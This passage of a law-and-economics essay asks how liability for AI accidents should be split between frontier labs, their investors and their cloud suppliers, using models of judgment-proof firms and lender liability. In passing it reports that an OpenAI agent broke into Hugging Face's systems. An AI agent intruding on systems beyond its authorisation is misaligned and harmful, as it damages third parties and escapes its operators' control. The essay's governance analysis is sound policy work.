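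| US banking law: the 2020 control rule | Yes | Management or policies generally | Yes, if its shares carry votes |

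## How much responsibility an investor should bear

An investor that may have to pay for a lab's mistakes will change the terms on which it invests. The new terms may make the lab more or less careful, so a rule that seems fair to victims could also lead to more people being harmed. Economists studied this problem in the 1980s and 1990s, mostly in the case of polluters and their banks.

### A lab that can't pay for the harm it causes

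Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it can't pay what a court orders it to pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explained why this affects safety as well as compensation. An electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage. The company can't lose more than its $100 million, so it treats a far larger disaster as if it cost only that much. It may spend too little on safety, and may build a plant it wouldn't have built if it had to pay for all the damage.

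Suppose a lab spends *x* on care, the chance of an accident is then *p(x)*, and an accident would cause harm *h*. Society does best when *x + p(x)h* is as small as possible. If the lab's assets, *y*, are smaller than *h*, the lab will try to minimise *x + p(x)y* instead, and it will usually choose too little care.

Suppose a lab is worth $100 million and its model could cause $1 billion of harm. An extra round of safety tests costs $950,000 and cuts the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. The tests reduce the expected harm to society by $10 million, far more than they cost. They reduce the lab's own expected loss by only $1 million, which is 1% of its value. That is still slightly more than the tests cost, so the lab runs them. A lab worth $60 million would save only $600,000 and would skip them.

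This calculation assumes strict liability, under which the lab pays for an accident however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, the lab pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court would regard the tests as reasonable care, a lab worth 60 can avoid an expected loss of 1.2 by spending 0.95 on them, so it runs them after all. Shavell found that the judgment-proof problem is less severe under negligence for this reason. But a court has to know which tests a careful lab would have run, which is hard to establish for a new kind of model.

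Anthropic was worth more than $1 trillion at the price of its November share sale, so it could pay for almost any ordinary accident. The judgment-proof problem arises for catastrophes and for smaller labs. It could be worse than a lab's market value suggests, because much of that value might disappear after a disaster, and victims might have to compete with cloud companies and other creditors for what was left.

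### How investor liability can cause more accidents

Making a rich investor pay the damages a lab can't cover could make accidents more frequent, as Pitchford (1995) found in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*

In the example, the investor would have to pay the remaining 900 after an accident. It will want to recover that expected cost from the lab, perhaps by charging more for chips or taking a larger share of revenue. The lab will have nothing left after an accident, so the investor has to collect the money when no accident happens.

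If the investor expects the lab to run the tests, its expected cost is 1% of 900, or 9. To collect 9 on average, it has to charge about 9.1 in the 99% of cases without an accident. That leaves the lab with only 90.9 to lose. The tests then save it 0.91, which is less than they cost, so the lab skips them. An investor that foresees this expects to pay 18 and charges about 18.4, which makes the tests worth even less to the lab.

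| Arrangement | What an accident would cost the decision-maker | What the tests save it | Does the lab run the tests? | Chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab alone is liable | 100 | 1.00 | Yes | 1% |
| The investor pays 900 and charges as if the lab will run the tests | 90.9 | 0.91 | No | 2% |
| The investor pays 900 and charges as if the lab won't | 81.6 | 0.82 | No | 2% |
| The investor pays 900 and can require the tests | 1,000 for the two companies together | 10 | Yes | 1% |

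Victims receive the full 1,000 instead of 100, but accidents are twice as common. Pitchford therefore preferred partial liability, under which the investor pays some of the shortfall. In the example, the lab would still run the tests if the investor had to pay no more than about 245. Between 245 and 495, the lab would run them only if the investor trusted it to do so and charged it less. Above 495, it would skip them regardless.

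The numbers depend on several assumptions. An accident has one possible size and takes everything the lab has. Neither company pays extra to avoid risk. The investor breaks even, can't see whether the lab runs the tests, and can't make the lab promise to run them. Running the tests takes effort but doesn't use up money that victims could otherwise collect.

The example also depends on what the tests cost. If they cost 0.5, the lab would run them under every arrangement. If they cost 5, it would skip them even without investor liability, although society would gain from them. Investor liability does damage only when the lab barely finds a precaution worthwhile. A real lab chooses among hundreds of precautions, so this is probably true of some, but we don't know how many or how important they are.

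Boyer and Laffont (1995), in *Environmental Protection, Producer Insolvency and Lender Liability*, raised another objection. Pitchford takes the owner's wealth as given, but a lender that has to pay for accidents has a reason to choose an owner who can pay for them. Investor liability might then steer money towards the richest labs, which have more to lose from an accident, but new labs would find it harder to compete.

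### When the investor can see the tests

If the investor can check whether the lab runs the tests, it can make them a condition of its funding. The two companies together would have to pay 1,000 after an accident, so the tests cost 0.95 and save them 10. The lab benefits too, because the investor can halve what it charges the lab. *Environmental Risks and Bank Liability* (Boyer and Laffont, 1994) reaches the same conclusion with a more detailed model. If a bank can observe both the borrower's profits and its precautions, making the bank fully liable leads to the right amount of lending and care.

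The judge in *Fleet Factors*, the lender liability case, thought that lenders facing liability would investigate their borrowers and insist on proper waste treatment. Boyer and Laffont point out that this assumes lenders can get the information.

Full liability has another drawback when a bank can't observe precautions. Suppose the lab's new model would earn the two companies 15 before any accident costs. If the lab runs the tests, the tests and expected harm together cost 10.95, so the project is worth doing. If it doesn't, expected harm alone costs 20. An investor that must cover the harm and can't tell whether the lab will run the tests may refuse to fund the model at all. Boyer and Laffont found that full liability can stop too many worthwhile projects while still producing too little care in those that go ahead. Partial liability sometimes solves this. In other cases, the share of liability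 needed to produce enough care is so large that the bank won't lend without a subsidy.

Bargaining power also matters. Pitchford's lender only breaks even, so it has to pass on any new cost. Balkenborg (2001) showed that liability works better when the financier has most of the bargaining power, according to Hiriart and Martimort's *The Benefits of Extended Liability* (2005).

Suppose a powerful investor already takes 10 from the lab whenever no accident happens. The lab then has 90 to lose and skips the tests. If the investor took slightly less than 5 instead, the lab would have enough at stake to run them, but an investor that isn't liable has no reason to give up the difference. Once the investor has to pay 900 after an accident, the tests are worth 9 to it, so giving up about 5 is worthwhile. It can't charge the lab more, because 10 is the most the lab will accept. In *How Liable Should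 a Lender Be?*, a reply to his critics, Pitchford (2001) accepted that a creditor's bargaining power and wealth reduce the perverse effect he had found.

Cloud investors have large assets, but their bargaining power varies. A merger review could provide useful evidence of that power if the authority examines whether a lab can refuse its supplier's terms. That evidence wouldn't show whether the investor can see the lab's safety tests, which matters more in these models. Shavell made the general point in 1986, when he wrote that extending liability to other parties reduces risk to the degree that they have assets at stake and "can control injurers' actions".

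In the Cloud A and Cloud B example, the lab skipped six weeks of tests to reach the revenue target tied to Cloud A's $3 billion, and a fraud followed. Cloud A didn't know the tests had been skipped. If the law had made Cloud A liable, Cloud A might have demanded to see the tests before agreeing to invest. Or it might have raised its chip prices to cover the risk, which would have left the lab with less to lose. An investor's choice between these responses depends largely on how easily it can judge a lab's tests.

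### Making the lab liable and insured

The simplest design makes the lab alone liable and requires it to insure against the harm. Political support for liability grew in 2026, when the Trump administration embraced it as a way to enforce AI safety. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflicts over who will pay. Senators from both parties have also pushed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. A cloud investor that builds a lab's model into its own products would presumably count as a user, but one that only provides money and chips is neither a maker nor a user in the ordinary sense.

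Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would apply an old rule of American injury law, under which someone who carries on an "ultrahazardous" activity, such as blasting with explosives, pays for the harm it causes even if they took every reasonable precaution. Porcaro argues that advanced AI belongs in this category because nobody can fully remove the risk it poses to computer systems. He was writing after an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reportedly took nearly a week to realise it was responsible. An investor could hardly have noticed sooner, which is a good reason to place liability for this kind of accident on the lab.

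Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability might not work, could hold back open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The last worry makes sense if a lab has to pay for what its customers do with a model, because it may then prefer to build the products itself.

A lab may not buy enough insurance voluntarily. If the lab worth 100 insured against the full 1,000 of harm, nine-tenths of its premium would cover harm it would never have to pay for. That is why Shavell considered compulsory insurance. If the insurer can check the tests, it will charge 10 if the lab runs them and 20 if it doesn't, so the lab will run them. If the insurer can't check, a fully insured lab has no reason to run them, and insurance has the same perverse effect as investor liability, with the insurer in the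 investor's place.

An insurer of frontier AI companies needs to understand their models. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer owned by the companies it covers. It would enforce standards, have members review each other's incidents, and pay for shared safety research. Members would have the expertise to judge each other's precautions and a reason to do so, since they would share the cost of claims. But there are only a few frontier labs, so one catastrophe could exhaust the fund, and competitors might be reluctant to show each other their test results.

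In the Cloud A example, compulsory insurance could have worked well. An insurer might have refused to cover the new model until the lab completed all ten weeks of tests, and the lab would have had to weigh that refusal against Cloud A's $3 billion. Compulsory insurance puts pressure on the lab, which is the company best able to prevent the fraud. It doesn't depend on investors' contracts, so they can't escape it by redrafting them, and it works the same way however many investors there are. It also gives them no reason to avoid asking about safety. But it would leave the revenue target in place, so the insurer would have to counteract the incentive that target creates.

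Shavell also considered requiring a minimum level of assets. A rule that a lab must be worth 1,000 to train such a model would end the judgment-proof problem in the example, but it would also exclude a lab worth 100 that could easily afford the expected harm of 10.

### Disclosing influence to a safety regulator

A second design would require labs and investors to tell a safety regulator about every term that lets an investor affect a model's release, or that pays either company more or less depending on when the model is released. This would include side letters, such as the one that gave Google its right to consult Anthropic's managers. The regulator could keep the terms confidential.

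Hiriart and Martimort's model gives a good reason to start with the contracts. In it, an investor's payments to a company can weaken the company's incentive to take care. If a regulator can control those payments, making more of the investor's wealth available to victims doesn't make the company safer. That added liability becomes useful when the regulator can't control the payments, because it gives the investor a reason to write better terms itself. They add that environmental regulators generally lack the legal rights or expertise to control such contracts. An AI safety regulator would probably lack them too at first.

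Disclosure alone wouldn't have stopped the fraud. But the regulator would have known about the $3 billion target before the lab changed its launch date, and could have asked whether the lab had shortened its tests. If the regulator also had power over the contract, it could have required Cloud A to extend the deadline whenever an independent auditor agreed that the lab needed more time for safety tests. That would have removed the pressure without making Cloud A judge the model.

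Companies could try to avoid disclosure by replacing written rights with informal understandings. A broad definition and penalties for concealment would make this harder, though no regulator would find every conversation. Disclosure is unlikely to discourage oversight, because reporting a right is much less of a burden than giving it up. It also works well when there are several investors, because a regulator that saw every contract could notice that two investors' targets were due in the same month, even if neither investor knew about the other's.

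### A duty to supervise above a threshold

Above a certain level of influence, an investor could have a duty to ask for the lab's test results before each major release and to tell the regulator if the lab refuses. Under the rule adapted from US banking law, which counts equity and compute, both Cloud A and Cloud B could have this duty.

This could have revealed the missing tests. Cloud A would have had to ask for ten weeks of results and would have received four, and Cloud B would have received the same incomplete file. Each might still have relied on the other to read it properly, so the law would have to require each investor to give its own written assessment or let them jointly appoint one expert.

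The main criticism is that the investor may not be competent to carry out the duty. A bank's owner can usually understand the bank's accounts, but a cloud company that doesn't train frontier models may not know which tests are missing. The duty could then amount to signing a form every few months. It would work better if the regulator published a list of expected tests, so that the investor mainly had to check for gaps.

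Equity and compute are safer measures than consultation rights, which investors could give up without losing much. Some investors would still stay just below the threshold, and a lab could split its compute orders among more suppliers to keep each of them under it. The regulator would therefore need the power to include an investor below the threshold when it had evidence of unusual influence.

### Liability for taking part in safety decisions

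An investor could instead be liable only if it took part in the decision that caused the harm, as US law has required for lenders to polluters since 1996. This rule fits the economic models well. Unlike an investor with no part in the decision, one whose staff vote on a release can see the test results and change the outcome, so the threat of having to pay gives it a reason to vote carefully.

In the fraud example, neither Cloud A nor Cloud B would owe anything, because neither took part in the decision to cut the tests. The design therefore exempts an investor that could have prevented the harm by changing a date in its own contract. A legislature could narrow this gap by counting an investor as taking part if it knowingly refused to move a deadline when the lab asked for more time to finish safety tests. The investor would then share responsibility for the result.

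Under this design, an investor would find it fairly hard to avoid responsibility by rewording a contract, because a court would look at what people did. But an investor could avoid it by staying out of safety decisions, and some investors would have made better decisions than the lab. The law can reduce this problem by protecting monitoring, as it does for lenders, and by protecting investors that vote against a release. An investor that voted in favour after reading a bad report would not be protected.

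If a lab has several investors, a court could examine each one's conduct separately. That would take time and evidence, but the court wouldn't have to work out each investor's share of the overall influence on the lab.

### Duties on compute suppliers

The law could also regulate cloud companies as suppliers, whether or not they own any part of a lab. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues proposed that compute providers help enforce AI rules by securing their infrastructure, keeping records, verifying what customers do and acting against those that break the rules. They argued that providers can often use information they mostly already have to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much compute it has used, without reading the customer's data. California's vetoed SB 1047 took a similar approach and included a power to shut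 down training runs.

Such records could have helped in the fraud example. If Cloud A's data showed that training ended in August and the lab began serving millions of customers four weeks later, a regulator would know the lab couldn't have completed ten weeks of tests in between. But the records wouldn't show which tests the lab had dropped or whether the model could imitate bank staff.

When a lab splits a training run among several suppliers, each may see too little of it to know that it must be reported. Suppose the law requires a report on any training run above 10²⁶ calculations, and the lab uses 1.5 × 10²⁶, divided in the same proportions as the rest of its compute. Cloud A provides 0.9 × 10²⁶ and Cloud B 0.45 × 10²⁶, so neither sees a run above the threshold. The regulator would have to collect reports on smaller runs and add them up, or require the lab to tell each supplier the total.

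A cloud company can't escape a supplier's duty by giving up votes, notes or a board observer. A lab could move its training to a country without such a rule, or buy its own data centres, though both take time and a lot of money. The duty probably wouldn't discourage oversight, provided that honest reporting didn't make the supplier liable for the model. Its main weakness is that shutting down a model is a drastic step, and a supplier with an interest in competing models might be too quick to take it. A regulator could make that decision itself and require the supplier only to carry it out.

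The EU has recently regulated two cloud companies because of their position, without having to prove that they control anyone. On 8 December 2026 the Commission named Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, which gives extra duties to companies that many businesses depend on to reach their customers. Neither service met the law's numerical thresholds, according to the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* lists among its reasons the companies' size, their long-standing lead, and technical features that make it difficult for customers to leave. Their large investments in AI services reinforce that position. Both companies have six months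 to comply.

This process addresses some of the objections to merger tests. The Commission could examine dependence that had grown over nearly two decades without needing a recent deal to justify a review. It also assessed Amazon and Microsoft separately and imposed duties on both. A safety regulator could designate the main compute suppliers to frontier labs in the same way.

It would have to choose its own criteria, though. The December decisions don't cover Google's cloud, although Anthropic owes Google more in minimum payments than it owes Amazon or Microsoft. A company's importance to European retailers and hospitals isn't a good measure of its importance to a lab in California. The gatekeeper duties are also meant to give customers more choice, not to make models safer. If Cloud A had been a gatekeeper, the lab might have found it technically easier to leave, but Cloud B still wouldn't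 have had enough chips to replace Cloud A.

### Dividing the bill between several investors

If the law makes investors or suppliers pay what a lab can't, it has to divide the cost among them. Under proportional liability, each pays a fixed share. Under joint and several liability, the others also have to cover the share of anyone who can't pay.

Suppose victims of the fraud lose $10 billion and the lab can pay only $1 billion. If suppliers had to cover the rest in proportion to their compute, Cloud A would owe $5.4 billion, Cloud B $2.7 billion and the smaller suppliers $0.9 billion. Under joint and several liability, the two clouds would also have to pay the $0.9 billion if the smaller suppliers went bankrupt. Neither rule accounts for Cloud A's promise of money tied to revenue, which the other suppliers had not made.

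Boyd and Ingberman modelled this problem in 1994 with manufacturers and retailers. As Boyer and Laffont describe it, rich retailers facing joint and several liability prefer manufacturers that deal only with other rich retailers, because they don't want to cover damages that poor retailers can't pay. Poor retailers and poor manufacturers end up dealing with each other, which can leave victims unpaid. Under the same rule, Amazon or Google would probably press a lab to stop buying from small cloud companies, leaving it with fewer suppliers and more dependent on those that remained.

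Extending liability to investors can also spread financial trouble. Tirole has studied what happens when companies that guarantee another's liabilities may themselves be unable to pay, and extending liability creates further "snowball effects". The risk is small for Amazon but serious for a young cloud company that has borrowed heavily to buy chips for a single lab.

Lawmakers could limit an investor's exposure by requiring a bankrupt lab to pay victims before its other creditors. Boyer and Laffont describe a Canadian case from the early 1990s in which a court put the cost of safely closing a bankrupt company's oil wells ahead of its secured lenders. Under a similar rule for AI, a cloud company could lose the rent or loans a lab owed it, but it wouldn't have to contribute new money. The rule would affect a lender such as Broadcom more than it would shareholders, who are paid last in a bankruptcy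 anyway.

The table below compares the designs on the four points that matter most for a cloud investor.

| Design | Does it reach a company able to prevent the harm? | Can redrafting contracts avoid it? | Does it discourage useful oversight? | Can it handle several investors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab liability with compulsory insurance | Yes, the lab; it leaves Cloud A's revenue target in place | No | No | Yes, because investors have no duties |
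| Disclosure to a safety regulator | Indirectly, by alerting the regulator to the target | Partly, through informal understandings | Probably not | Yes, if the regulator sees every contract |
| Duty to supervise above a threshold | Yes, if Cloud A and Cloud B can judge the tests | Partly, by staying below the threshold | Only if oversight rights count towards it | Yes, if each gives its own assessment |
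| Liability for taking part | Only if the investor joined in the decision; it misses both clouds | Not easily, but investors can stay out of decisions | Yes, unless the law protects monitoring | Yes, by examining each one's conduct |
| Duties on compute suppliers | Partly; they can see compute but not most dangers | Not by changing a stake | Probably not | Yes, if the regulator combines their reports |

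### Combining the designs

The duty to supervise and liability for taking part work better together. The duty alone gives Cloud A information but little reason to act on it. Liability alone gives Cloud A a reason to be careful, but also a reason to remain ignorant. Cloud A can't choose to remain ignorant if the law requires it to ask for the test results. Once it knows that six weeks of tests are missing, it has to decide whether to insist on its deadline.

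If Cloud A tells the lab and the regulator about the gap and offers three more months to reach the target, but the lab launches anyway, Cloud A has done what we can reasonably expect of an investor and shouldn't have to pay. If Cloud A instead reads the results, says nothing and refuses to move the deadline, it should share the cost of the fraud with the lab. Pitchford's objection is weaker here because Cloud A can see the tests and make its funding conditional on them.

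Cloud B would have to ask for the same results and report the same gap, but it has no deadline that it could move. If it resells the lab's models, it could also hold back the new one until the lab finishes the tests. Once it has reported the gap, it should owe nothing further as an investor. The lab, backed by an insurer, would remain fully liable to the victims, so they wouldn't have to wait for a court to decide what Cloud A knew.
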